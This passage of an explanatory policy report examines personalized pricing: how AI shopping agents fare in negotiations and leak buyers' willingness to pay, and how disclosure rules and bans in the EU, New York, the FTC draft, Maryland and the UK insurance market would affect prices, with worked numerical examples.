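The average share ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from OpenAI's o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. If an item is worth $100 to the buyer and the seller would accept $60, the first share means a price of about $95 and the second a price of about $75.

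Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer because it conceded quickly and settled early, which showed the seller how much it would pay. It also reached agreement less often, in 86% of the negotiations where both sides could have gained, compared with 98% for o3, which conceded more slowly. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions.

Sellers had an advantage in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price. When o3 bargained against itself, the buyer got only 32% of the gains. Equally good agents therefore don't guarantee an even split.

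*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, found smaller percentage losses for buyers when older models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. Against a strong seller, the weaker buyer agents paid 1% to 2% more than a strong one did. Weak sellers earned 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. These percentages are relative to the whole price, while Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues measured shares of the gap between the two secret prices. In the $100 example, a price of $97 instead of $95 is 2% higher, but it cuts the buyer's gain from $5 to $3.

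Zhu and colleagues also gave the buyers' agents different budgets. Agents with more to spend won smaller discounts, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. Part of this is automatic, since an agent whose budget is below the list price can't pay it. But agents with generous budgets also tended to accept an offer as soon as it was within their limit. Some of the weaker models revealed the budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

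### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give an agent a spending limit instead of a personal description. In the headphone experiment, a limit revealed much less than a description, and a firm limit nearly closed the gap in flight recommendations for most capable models. But an agent that knows only the limit can't tell that its user needs headphones for long flights, and it may treat the limit as a target. A buyer could state a limit below what they would pay, but they might then miss a purchase they would have been happy with.

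Telling the agent to be discreet won't solve the problem that Alavi and Nozari describe, because the agent reveals the buyer's willingness to pay through ordinary, useful questions. They propose three changes to how agents work, none of which they tested:

- **An anonymizing intermediary** would turn the buyer's description into a generic request before any seller saw it. The seller would learn less, but so would the agent choosing the product, and the buyer might get a worse match.
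- **Rotating profiles** would present the buyer differently from one session to the next. A seller could not build up a consistent picture of them, but the agent would sometimes shop as somebody with different tastes.
- **Pooling many buyers' conversations** would keep any one seller from linking a conversation to a person. However, a seller that sets its price during the conversation may not need to know who the buyer is.

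An intermediary could also supply the partial proofs that Ali and colleagues model, for example by confirming that a buyer's income falls within a range without revealing the figure. They suggest that regulators might limit how such intermediaries pass on information, or provide the verification themselves. The buyer would still have to trust the intermediary with the full data, and the intermediary would need to choose ranges that lower prices.

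Priyanshu and colleagues argue that, for the agent's own recommendations, hiding individual facts is not enough, and that developers should restrict what an agent infers from personal data and how it uses those inferences. They do not say how developers could do this, and they did not test telling the agent not to profile its user. A complete ban on using financial information would also have a drawback, because someone short of money may want the agent to consider that without being asked.

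A better agent helps the shopper who can afford one. Zhu and colleagues note that a shopper using a small model on a phone may face a merchant using a much larger one in a data centre. Shoppers with the weakest agents could then pay the most, whether or not they have the most to spend.

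## What disclosure can do

In Acquisti and Varian's model, tracking stopped being profitable once keen film buyers understood how the seller used their records. Disclosure rules are meant to give real shoppers the same understanding. Someone who knows that a price is personalized can compare it with prices elsewhere, hide the data used to set it, or leave. A seller that expects enough people to do this has less to gain from raising anyone's price.

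The buyers in that model knew the seller's exact pricing rule, including which purchase would raise which later price, but people learn much less from real notices.

### Four things a notice can tell a buyer

A notice can tell a buyer up to four things:

- that the price is personal
- what data the seller used
- whether the data raised or lowered the price
- what the baseline price is

Suppose every other shop sells the kettle Ana wants for $40. Her shop charges $36, $39, $41 or $44, each equally often, depending on the customer's data, and it offers her the kettle for $44. Ana knows that the shop's personal prices are $1 or $4 above or below the price elsewhere, but she doesn't know what that price is. Finding out would take time she values at $2.

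| What the notice tells Ana | Average saving she can expect from checking elsewhere | Worth $2 of her time? |
|---|---|---|
| No notice, so she assumes $44 is the going rate | $0 | No |
| The price is personal | $1.25 | No |
| Her data raised the price | $2.50 | Yes |
| The baseline price is $40 | $4 | Yes |

If Ana knows only that the price is personal, it has an even chance of being a discount, so checking isn't worth her time. Knowing the baseline price is also better than knowing only that her data raised the price. A shopper offered the kettle for $41 would spend $2 worth of time to save $1 if told only of an increase, but would buy it without checking if told the baseline.

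How much a buyer gains from knowing what data the seller used depends on the data. If Ana learns from the notice that the price reflects how rarely she compares shops, she can guess that the seller raised it, and next time she can browse privately. A notice that lists "location and purchase history" may not help her do either.

### The European Union's notice

Since May 28, 2022, online sellers in the European Union have had to tell buyers, before they commit to a purchase, if the price was personalized using automated decision-making. The duty comes from a 2019 directive that amended the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. It covers distance and doorstep sales, but not prices in physical shops or dynamic pricing without personalization. Sellers do not have to reveal which data they used, whether the data raised the price, or what anyone else would pay.

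In 2022, after the Dutch consumer authority took action against the shopping platform Wish, the company stopped personalizing prices rather than label them as personalized. In April 2022, the dating app Tinder stopped charging younger users less for its premium services, but it kept offering discounts to people whom its software identified as unlikely to pay the standard price. In March 2024, after talks with the European Commission and national consumer authorities, Tinder promised to tell users that software personalizes these discounts and why they are getting one, for example because they had shown no interest in the premium service at its standard price.

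That disclosure is much more useful than the bare notice the directive requires. A Tinder user who reads it learns that the price is below the standard one and that turning down the standard price can lead to a discount. Someone who would have paid in full could decide to wait, as the keen film buyers did.

In both cases, the regulators had to discover the personalized prices themselves. A seller that omits the required notice looks like one that charges everyone the same price, so an authority can't tell that the seller is breaking the rule without first detecting the personalized pricing, which outside auditors have found difficult.

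### New York's label

In May 2025, New York State passed the first American law requiring sellers to disclose personalized pricing. A seller that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data must display this sentence beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

The state's attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed, according to BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*. Buyers cannot sue under the law. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* notes that the law does not cap a seller's total liability, so a large website could face heavy fines if each unlabelled price counted as a violation.

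According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the exceptions cover certain insurers and financial institutions, ride-hailing companies that use location only to calculate a fare from the distance and length of a trip, and some offers to existing subscribers at less than their contract price. Otherwise, the disclosure wording is the same for a discount as for an increase.

The National Retail Federation sued New York in early July 2025, arguing that the compulsory label violated its members' right to free speech, PYMNTS's *Retail Group Sues New York Over Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure* reported. A federal judge rejected the challenge and considered the label factually accurate, according to Gadget Review's *NYC Just Forced Companies to Admit They're Spying on You*. The law took effect on November 10, four months later than planned. American courts more readily allow compulsory statements that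 are purely factual, which favours a bare label over one that warns shoppers that the seller may be overcharging them.

There is little evidence on compliance. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* begins by asking readers whether they have noticed the label on their food delivery app, which suggests that some apps display it. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) reports that the attorney general demanded answers from Instacart about algorithmic pricing that year. Neither fact shows what share of the sellers who should use the label do so.

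Full compliance could also make the label less informative. A seller risks a fine by leaving the label off, but risks little by putting it on every price. A shopper who sees the label on everything can't use it to distinguish a $36 kettle from a $44 one. The New York City Council has since voted for a ban instead.

### When the FTC would treat silence as unlawful

The FTC's draft policy statement of August 19, 2026, applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, to personalized pricing. The FTC argues that a seller probably breaks this law if it personalizes a price without adequate notice in a market where buyers reasonably expect their data not to affect the price. Its main examples are shops and retail websites. The FTC accepts that people expect insurance premiums and interest rates to vary with personal circumstances, and ride fares to vary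 with local supply and demand.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead buyers who are acting reasonably, and if the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do. In the FTC's view, silence can meet this test. Ana reasonably thinks everyone sees $44, the shop knows that they don't, and the truth might have led her to try another shop or a private browser window. A notice can also be deceptive if it gives the wrong reason for the price. The FTC's example is a buyer who believes that a price is a discount for past purchases, when the seller has raised it because of data on the buyer's disposable income.

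A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that buyers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to buyers or competition. The FTC says that a higher price may be a substantial injury, and that buyers may be unable to avoid it if they don't know the price is personalized. It adds that sellers could provide any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding the practice.

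To give adequate notice, a seller would have to tell buyers that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with what types of data. Describing a price as "specially selected" would probably mislead buyers. The FTC would probably accept a notice that the price reflects the seller's estimate of the buyer's willingness to pay, based on the buyer's earlier purchases through the same account, if that were accurate and complete.

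The FTC compares its approach with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that act, a lender that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell them so, and the borrower can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. This protection is stronger than the proposed pricing notice, because the FTC's statement would not give shoppers a right to correct the data, even if they learned that a retailer had wrongly classed them as wealthy.

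#### The FTC's seven examples

All seven of the FTC's examples involve higher prices, and in most of them the data suggest that the buyer has an unusual need or few alternatives. A notice would help some of these buyers much more than others.

| Why the seller charges more | What a buyer could do after reading a notice |
|---|---|
| A rider has no competing ride-hailing apps | Install one |
| An online shopper is inside the retailer's store or car park | Check the price again from home |
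| A grocery delivery customer has several children and is buying milk | Try another grocer |
| A customer buying home-security cameras has recently been the victim of a crime | Try another retailer |
| A hotel guest is travelling to a funeral | Try another hotel, if one has a room |
| A food delivery customer is unlikely or unable to leave home | Try another delivery service, if one is available |
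| A rider needs to reach a medical facility in an emergency | Very little |

A rider without competing apps can install one in a few minutes, and the company would then lose its reason for charging more. But a rider with a medical emergency may pay whatever the app asks, however clear the notice is. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, uses the emergency example to argue that disclosure is sometimes not enough.

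#### The limits and status of the draft

The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not authorized it to prohibit personalized pricing outright. It takes no position on whether some forms could be unfair even with full disclosure. The statement would have no legal force of its own, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law.

The two commissioners approved the draft policy statement unanimously. The FTC extended the public comment deadline to September 25, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and the statement is still a draft. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which opened its own inquiry in March, has asked the FTC for a briefing. The committee is concerned that buyers often can't tell whether a seller has used their data to set a price.

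State attorneys general have suggested a more demanding notice. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Deliver Input on FTC's Food Delivery Fee ANPRM* (2026), they responded to an earlier FTC proposal on food delivery fees by recommending a separate rule on personalized pricing for delivery platforms. The rule would require platforms to disclose how far a price was from a fixed reference price, and the factors and data behind it.

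| Rule or proposal | Price is personal | Data used | Raised or lowered | Baseline price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York label | Yes | Only "personal data" | No | No |
| FTC draft | Yes | Types of data and basis | Not listed, but misleading buyers about it may be deceptive | No |
| Attorneys general's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these notices covers steering, such as putting a $70 kettle at the top of Ana's search results, even though audits have found much more evidence of steering than of personalized pricing.

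### What consumer groups and industry want changed

Consumer Reports welcomed the draft, but other consumer groups consider disclosure too weak. EPIC, a privacy organization, filed a comment with four other groups, arguing that a notice "does not lower the price charged" and gives people no realistic way to act on it. The five groups want the FTC to withdraw its statement that it can't prohibit the practice, and to consider a binding rule that bans it.

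Other proposals stop short of a complete ban. In February 2026, before the FTC published its draft, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) and other groups supported a petition for a binding disclosure rule. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) calls for limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving people control over how sellers use their information to set prices.

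NetChoice, an industry group that represents technology companies, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). The FTC itself admits that the extent of the practice is not well understood, which supports this objection. However, the statement would not burden sellers who don't personalize prices, and evidence is lacking partly because of the secrecy that the FTC wants to end.

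Retailers worry most about discounts. NACS (2026), the convenience stores' association, sees a risk to loyalty programmes. RILA's *Why Retail Must Engage in the FTC's Personalized Pricing Debate* describes these programmes as a voluntary exchange of customers' information for coupons. The law firm Faegre Drinker says in *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) that the FTC hasn't drawn a line between legitimate loyalty discounts and exploitative personalization.

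The FTC could exempt discounts, but it would need to define them carefully. If an exemption covered every price below the list price, a seller could set a high list price, send coupons to selected customers and never show a notice.

#### Gilman's objections

Daniel Gilman, a former FTC official now at the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the most detailed case against the draft in *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026). He prefers the draft to the broad rules the agency considered in 2022 but finds it vague. The duty to disclose depends on what buyers reasonably expect, but the FTC doesn't specify how many buyers must share that expectation or how much detail a notice needs. Gilman asks whether a grocer would have to post a sign at the entrance describing its data sources and AI models, and whether anyone would read it.

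The second question is easier to answer than Gilman suggests, because the FTC's sample of an acceptable notice is only one sentence long. The first points to a real gap. If personalized pricing became common enough, shoppers might also stop expecting uniform prices, which would weaken the FTC's reason for requiring a notice.

Gilman also disputes the FTC's suggestion that buyers are less likely to benefit as personalization becomes more sophisticated, and says that none of the research the FTC cites supports it. That is a slight overstatement, since consumer surplus in the ZipRecruiter simulations fell on average as the system used more groups of features. But the sources don't establish a general trend, and Rhodes and Zhou, whom the FTC cites, find that the effect can go either way.

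Gilman also cites Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues' study of a European ride-hailing platform. Gilman reports that 62.5% of the platform's customers would be better off with personalized prices than with uniform ones. Average prices would fall slightly, but so would average consumer welfare, because the customers least sensitive to price would pay more. Gilman asks whether such a case calls for legal action. Even if most customers gain, the seller may still have misled the minority, who might have gone elsewhere if they had known.

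Gilman's last objection is that disclosure can hurt the buyers who gain from personalized pricing, even if their own notices describe a genuine discount. The FTC assumes that sellers can disclose personalized pricing and still provide its benefits, but customers may change their behaviour once they see a notice. If enough of them resent a labelled price, the seller may return to charging everyone the same. Customers who had been paying more would then pay less, but the others would lose their discount.

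### Whether notices change what people do

In 2021, the OECD published results from a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile that tested notices about personalized pricing on people making online purchases. The notices had only a limited effect on whether participants recognized and understood personalized pricing, and no significant effect on what they bought.

Participants in a laboratory may care less about a price than they would at home, and a different notice might work better. Even so, the result is awkward for both the FTC and its critics. If people ignore notices, disclosure will do little to protect them, as EPIC argues. But a seller could also cite the result to argue that its silence was not material, because disclosure would not have changed its customers' behavior.

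People respond more to personalized pricing when they know what to change. Inácio Bó, Li Chen and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested this in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023). Participants answered a survey about themselves, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price of a product. Many changed their answers to get a lower price. They were more successful when the context of the questions was similar to that of the product, because they could more easily guess how their answers affected the price. When the contexts were less similar, participants asked for less privacy and made worse choices about it.

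Buyers can probably guess how their answer to a question about headphones would affect the price of headphones, but not how their scrolling speed would, which is a good argument for naming the data in a notice. In a 2023 Pew Research survey that the FTC cites, 67% of Americans reported understanding little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data. A label that says only that a price is personalized would not tell them much more. A list of data types may not help either if the seller uses hundreds of features and no single one has much effect.

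Notices can also influence sellers by making customers angry. Anna Priester and colleagues (2020) found that people considered prices set for individuals using personal information less fair than prices set for broader groups. Similarly, in Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius's Dutch surveys, people disliked online price discrimination but accepted student discounts, whose terms everyone can see.

These studies measure opinions, and people who call a price unfair may still pay it. But ZipRecruiter's price cap and Instacart's decision to end its price tests suggest that some sellers take the risk seriously. In Instacart's case, the important information came from comparing many shoppers' prices, and a notice on one person's screen wouldn't have revealed it.

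### How many buyers must act on a notice

A notice can lower prices even for people who don't read it, if the seller can't tell who reads it. Suppose the kettle costs the shop $30 to supply and every notice gives the $40 baseline price. Shoppers who read the notice will look elsewhere if they could save more than $2, so the shop can charge them at most $42. Those who ignore it will pay $44.

At $42, the shop keeps every shopper and earns $12 from each. At $44, it earns $14 from each shopper who ignores the notice and nothing from the rest. If 5% of shoppers act on the notice, the higher price earns an average of $13.30 per shopper, so the shop has no reason to change it. If 20% do, the average falls to $11.20, and the shop earns more by charging everyone in this group $42. The lower price becomes more profitable when more than about one shopper in seven acts on the notice.

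The OECD's result suggests that one in seven may be optimistic. The shop could also learn which customers react to notices and lower the price only for them. AI shopping agents might help, because they can read every notice and check other shops with almost no effort. If sellers had to publish the baseline price in machine-readable form, it might affect many more purchases.

New York's label would not have this effect in Ana's case, even if everybody read it. Acting on it would save her an expected $1.25 but take effort she values at $2, so she still pays $44, though she knows slightly more about why. The EU's notice has the same weakness. Both disclosure rules may still discourage sellers who fear embarrassment, and they give regulators a simple offence to prosecute when an audit finds personalized prices.

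The FTC's draft would help buyers more when they can change or withhold the data used to set the price. If a notice lists the account's purchase history, the buyer can log out and check the price again in seconds. Buyers can do less about a price based on their postcode.

The baseline price is the most useful thing a seller could disclose, because it lets buyers see how much they could save. It is also the easiest to manipulate. A shop could set a list price of $50 that almost nobody pays and present Ana's $44 as a discount, much as Consumer Reports accused Uber of doing with crossed-out fares. The FTC cites a long-standing rule that sellers may not falsely claim that a product ordinarily sells for more. A rule could go further and define the baseline as the price a new visitor, about whom the seller has no data, would see at the same moment. But a shop with many regular customers could raise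 even that price and lose little business, because only its few newcomers would be charged that price.

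## What bans and limits on pricing systems can do

A ban or limit restricts the seller's software directly, so unlike a disclosure rule, it can protect buyers who don't read notices or act on them. But the software still picks the most profitable price it is allowed to charge, and some rules allow prices that are nearly as bad for buyers as the ones they forbid.

| What the rule restricts | Example | How a profit-seeking system could adapt |
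|---|---|---|
| The data | No use of browsing history | Infer the same things from permitted data |
| The spread of prices | A cap, or a maximum gap between two groups | Raise the low prices, or stop serving people who would pay only those |
| The treatment of groups | Equal prices for new and renewing customers | Personalize by traits that the rule doesn't cover |
| The whole practice | No prices based on personal data | Raise the list price and send permitted discounts, or steer |

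### Restricting the data

Suppose a grocer has 1,000 customers, including 200 parents of small children, and charges the parents more because they rarely compare shops. A new law forbids the grocer to use data on family size, but it can still see who buys nappies, and 160 of the parents and 20 other customers do. If it charges nappy buyers the higher price, four-fifths of the parents still pay it, and so do 20 people the grocer never meant to target. Nobody has to program this evasion, because a demand model retrained without the family data gives more weight to whatever else predicts the same behaviour.

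Banning one more type of data may only shift the problem to other types. It can also backfire. In the ZipRecruiter simulations, some partial restrictions left buyers slightly worse off than full personalization did.

Another approach is to restrict what personal data can be used for. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as the One Fair Price Act, would prohibit businesses from collecting, using or selling personal data to personalize prices, with exceptions for some discounts. It also covers service providers, such as the pricing vendors in the FTC's 2024 study. A grocer could still keep purchase records to manage its stock, so an investigator would have to show that those records had also influenced a price.

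How a law defines personal data also matters. Proposed wording for New York City's bill covered only data collected through "surveillance technology". EPIC (2026) argued that dropping this condition would make the law easier to enforce. The bill that passed covers any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device.

It makes an exception for location data that customers provide, if the business uses the data to calculate trip or delivery fees or to assess local supply and demand. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* calls this a loophole. People in a neighbourhood with few grocers and poor public transport have little choice but to order deliveries, so a company could charge them more and attribute the higher price to local demand. The Princeton Review's regional prices showed that pricing by location can affect some ethnic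 groups more than others.

### Limiting the gap between prices

A rule can allow different prices but limit how different they are. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and at a price of p dollars, group A buys 10 − p units and group B buys 4 − p. The table shows the seller's most profitable response as the limit tightens.

| Largest gap allowed | Price for A | Price for B | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total gains |
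|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $5.00 | $2.00 | $29.00 | $14.50 | $43.50 |
| $2 | $4.50 | $2.50 | $28.50 | $16.25 | $44.75 |
| $1 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $27.00 | $18.50 | $45.50 |
| None | $5.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

The first two limits help buyers as a group, because the seller lowers A's price to avoid raising B's too far. When the law allows no price gap, the seller can earn at most $24.50 by serving both groups, at a price of $3.50. It charges $5 instead, which loses group B but earns $25. Buyers then have less surplus than they had without any rule.

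Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei prove a general version of this in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (2022). When demand is linear, as it is here, moving prices slightly closer together raises total gains, but moving them too close can leave total gains lower than with no limit. They also show that requiring the seller to serve equal shares of both groups, or to leave them equal consumer surplus, always reduces total gains in their linear model. The seller generally can't satisfy two of these requirements at once, even in simple cases.

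Total gains also don't show which buyers lose. In the example, group B's surplus falls from $2 to $1.13, then to $0.50, then to zero. If group B is the poorer group, a regulator might not want even the mildest limit.

A cap on the highest price avoids that problem as long as the seller has no reason to raise its lower prices. ZipRecruiter's $499 cap removed most of buyers' predicted loss. A legislature would find it much harder to choose a cap for every product in a shop, and would have to revise the caps as costs changed. Sellers could also move part of the price into a delivery fee.

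### Treating groups alike

Philipp Strack and Kai Hao Yang's *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* examines a rule that lets a seller offer each person a different price but bans discrimination. Among people who cost the same to serve, prices must not depend on a protected trait such as race or sex.

Suppose each group has two buyers, the product costs the seller nothing to supply, and the seller knows the most each buyer would pay. The buyers in group A value the product at $10 and $6, and those in group B at $8 and $4. Under the rule, the seller must offer the same pair of prices in both groups.

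| Rule | Prices | Profit | Group A's surplus | Group B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each buyer's willingness to pay | $28 | $0 | $0 |
| Same pair of prices in both groups | $8 and $4 | $24 | $4 | $0 |
| One price for everyone | $6 | $18 | $4 | $2 |

Under the equal-treatment rule, even a perfectly informed seller has to charge some buyers less than they would pay. Here the whole saving goes to group A, which was willing to pay more. That is a good result if group A consists of people with few alternatives, but not if they are simply richer. The rule can also prevent some people from buying. If the last buyer in group B would pay only $2, the seller earns more by offering both groups $8 and $6, so that buyer gets nothing, whereas with no rule the seller would have sold to them at $2.

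The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) bars large grocers and food delivery services from using data on legally protected traits in a way that denies a customer an advantage that others get. It defines such data to include information that identifies a trait "by implication", which could cover some proxies. It is less clear whether the definition covers postcodes, because even in a mostly Asian area like Flushing, Queens, an address does not identify any one resident's ethnicity.

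### The UK rule on loyal insurance customers

The largest real test of an equal-treatment rule concerns a simpler trait, whether someone is already a customer. British insurers used to attract new home and motor customers with low prices, then raise them at each renewal, especially for people their models predicted would stay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their level of risk.

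Since January 1, 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel, though prices can still vary with risk.

Suppose an insurer has 60 renewing customers who pay £260 each and 40 new ones who pay £180. If a rule requires it to charge everyone the same price and its total revenue doesn't change, that price is £228. Each renewing customer saves £32, and each new customer pays £48 more. People who switched insurers every year to get the introductory price lose from the rule, unless competition pushes the single price down far enough.

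The rule could strengthen or weaken competition. An insurer can no longer recover a first-year discount by overcharging the customer later, so it has less reason to offer one and has to attract people with a price it is willing to keep offering them. But if the bargains for new customers disappear, fewer people may bother to compare insurers. The FCA expected buyers to benefit overall and forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years.

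A simple comparison of premiums before and after 2022 cannot test that forecast, because rising claims costs pushed up British motor premiums soon after the rule took effect. The gap between what new and renewing customers with similar risks pay is a better measure of whether insurers comply, though it doesn't show whether customers as a whole pay less.

The rule is easier to enforce than most limits on personalized pricing because it concerns only one trait, which the insurer already records, and defines the baseline price as what the same person would pay as a new customer. An insurer could try to evade the rule by closing a product to new customers, which would leave no new-customer price to compare. In that case, the FCA requires the insurer to use the price of a closely matching product.

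### The American bans

#### Maryland

Maryland was the first state to restrict personalized pricing of groceries, according to DLA Piper. Governor Wes Moore signed the act on April 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. The act calls the practice "dynamic pricing", although it means setting a price for a specific customer using that customer's personal data.

The act is narrow. It applies to shops of at least 15,000 square feet that sell food exempt from sales tax, and to services that deliver such food. These businesses may not use personal data to set a *higher* price for that food. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists nine exceptions, including:

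- promotions, loyalty benefits and other temporary discounts
- prices that reflect local differences in cost, supply or demand
- prices for subscribers
- prices for customers who agree to provide personal data in exchange for them

The last of these could allow a good deal of personalized pricing. A grocer could raise its ordinary prices and offer better ones to anyone who accepts its app's terms, including consent to the use of their data. It could then set a different price for each person who agreed.

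#### New York City

New York City's bill is much broader, as *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) explains. It covers all kinds of goods and services from businesses that are based in the city or sell to people there. It bans prices set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing, even if the business tells customers in advance.

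The bill exempts insurance, pricing based on credit reports, and prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorizes. It also allows what it calls "bona fide custom discounts":

- **Loyalty schemes** that customers choose to join may offer different levels of discount based on past purchases, but the business may not combine the purchase history with other personal data.
- **Discounts for groups** such as veterans, teachers and older people are allowed if customers volunteer the information. The business may not infer it.

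In both cases, the business must clearly disclose the discount.

Each violation could cost a business up to $1,000. A business with fewer than 15 locations nationwide that operates mainly from physical premises in the city can avoid the penalty for a first violation if it corrects the problem and pays full refunds within 30 days. A business that personalizes prices or offers custom discounts must also let customers ask what personal data it considered in setting a price, and how.

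*Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that companies including Uber argued against the bill and that its sponsor, Council Speaker Julie Menin, disputed their case. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which would enforce the ban, supported it. Smalley reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the council's vote on November 12. In early December the bill was still awaiting the mayor's action, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). The ban would take effect a year after the bill becomes law.

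#### Other states

The One Fair Price Act would extend a similar ban to all of New York State and replace the label the state now requires. The legislature passed it in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Consumer Reports notes that Hochul can demand changes before signing, and that a state law could override the city's.

On July 23, New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed a California bill to ban surveillance pricing (Schwartz, 2026, *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). In November, Consumer Reports listed bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle, but not in California.

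### What counts as a genuine discount

Suppose a grocer charges everyone $4 for a carton of milk. Its software recommends $4.50 for hurried parents and $3.80 for everyone else. If the grocer raises the price only for those parents, it violates Maryland's act. But it could instead raise the shelf price to $4.50 and send everyone else a 70-cent coupon. Every shopper then pays what the software recommended, and the grocer can argue that it used personal data only for a promotion.

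A ban on personalized pricing that allows discounts has to define a genuine discount. Banning all discounts would also outlaw student prices and loyalty cards, which most people like. Maryland's act bans a "higher" price without defining the baseline, so a grocer who charges one shopper $4.50 and another $3.80 could argue that $4.50 is the regular price and $3.80 is a discount.

Under the One Fair Price Act, a genuine discount must be a reduction from a reference price that the seller has openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. The reference price includes any compulsory fees, so the seller can't hide part of it in a service charge. The seller must also disclose who qualifies for a custom discount and give it to everyone who does.

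Under these conditions, the grocer can still charge $4.50 for milk, because that would be a real price that anyone could pay, but it must publish a condition for the coupon, such as buying fewer than four cartons a month. Parents could then buy some of their milk elsewhere to qualify, much like the keen film buyers in Acquisti and Varian's model.

The Business Council of New York State (2026) objects that such rules prohibit harmless offers. It describes a shopper who leaves a winter coat in an online cart and gets an extra 10% off a week later. The council argues that an earlier version of the state bill would have banned this discount because an algorithm used the shopper's browsing history to lower the price for one person. The later version would let the shop tell that shopper about a sale open to everybody, but it still has no exception for discounts based on an abandoned cart.

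Whether the offer is harmless depends on everyone else's price. If the shop would have charged $200 for the coat anyway, the shopper who hesitated saves $20 and nobody loses. If the shop raised the price to $220 because it could win back hesitant shoppers with discounts, those shoppers pay $198 and everyone else pays $20 more. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, recommended in its comments to the FTC that regulators compare prices with a retailer's real internal baseline. That comparison could distinguish the two cases, but only if the regulator can see how the retailer set the $220 price.

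Purchase history is another difficult case. Consumer Reports gives the example of a retailer that offers a discount on nappies, but not to a customer who often buys baby products in the middle of the night with rush delivery. The retailer guesses that this customer is a desperate parent with no time to compare shops. Consumer Reports unsuccessfully asked the council to stop businesses from using purchase history this way.

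The state bill, unlike the city's, allows discounts for first-time customers outside any loyalty scheme. This protects a common way for sellers to compete for each other's customers. It also allows the kind of offer that the British rule ended in insurance, where introductory prices were low partly because loyal customers paid more.

Even a genuine discount can raise other people's prices, as the film seller's $4 student price did. New York City's bill would allow that price if buyers showed student cards, but would prohibit it if the seller had identified the students from browsing records.

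Steering and random price tests mostly fall outside these definitions. Ana's shop could still use her records to put the $70 kettle first, and a ban on personalized prices would give it more reason to invest in ranking software. Price tests like Instacart's may be legal because chance decides who sees which price. But a website often uses a cookie to keep a visitor in the same test group, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as using personal data to set a price.

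### Lost discounts and higher uniform prices

Businesses mainly argue that bans would end discounts. The Partnership for New York City (2026), a business group, expects companies facing different city and state rules to drop all data-based pricing in the city, leaving fewer discounts and weaker price competition. The Maryland Retailers Alliance argues in *SB 387 Food Retailers and Third-Party Food Delivery Service Providers* (2026) that shops with narrow margins need data-driven discounts to keep food affordable. NetChoice adds that a separate rule for one city is especially hard on small firms that sell across city and state lines.

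Some buyers would lose their discounts if personalized pricing were banned. At ZipRecruiter, replacing uncapped personalized prices with the optimal uniform price would raise the price for most employers but still help employers as a group. Capping personalized prices at $499 would help them nearly as much and preserve most of the discounts.

The argument for discounts is stronger where rivals compete closely for the same people. In the example of two shops on a street, a ban would double the average markup. Groceries are the most plausible real example, and they are the product Maryland chose to regulate.

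Maryland's act avoids much of this risk because it prohibits only price increases, so two supermarkets can keep sending coupons to each other's customers. But a supermarket can also raise its shelf prices and then offer coupons only to selected customers, so the act protects buyers well only if competition keeps the shelf price down. New York City's bill would block more of these schemes, but it would also block more price competition. For example, a supermarket couldn't send a coupon to people whose browsing data suggested that they shopped at a rival.

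Compliance costs are harder to assess. A shop that charges everyone the same price has nothing to change, but a chain that personalizes prices might prefer to stop everywhere instead of running two systems, as Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports suggested to Smalley. In that case, New York City's rule would help or harm buyers who live far outside the city.

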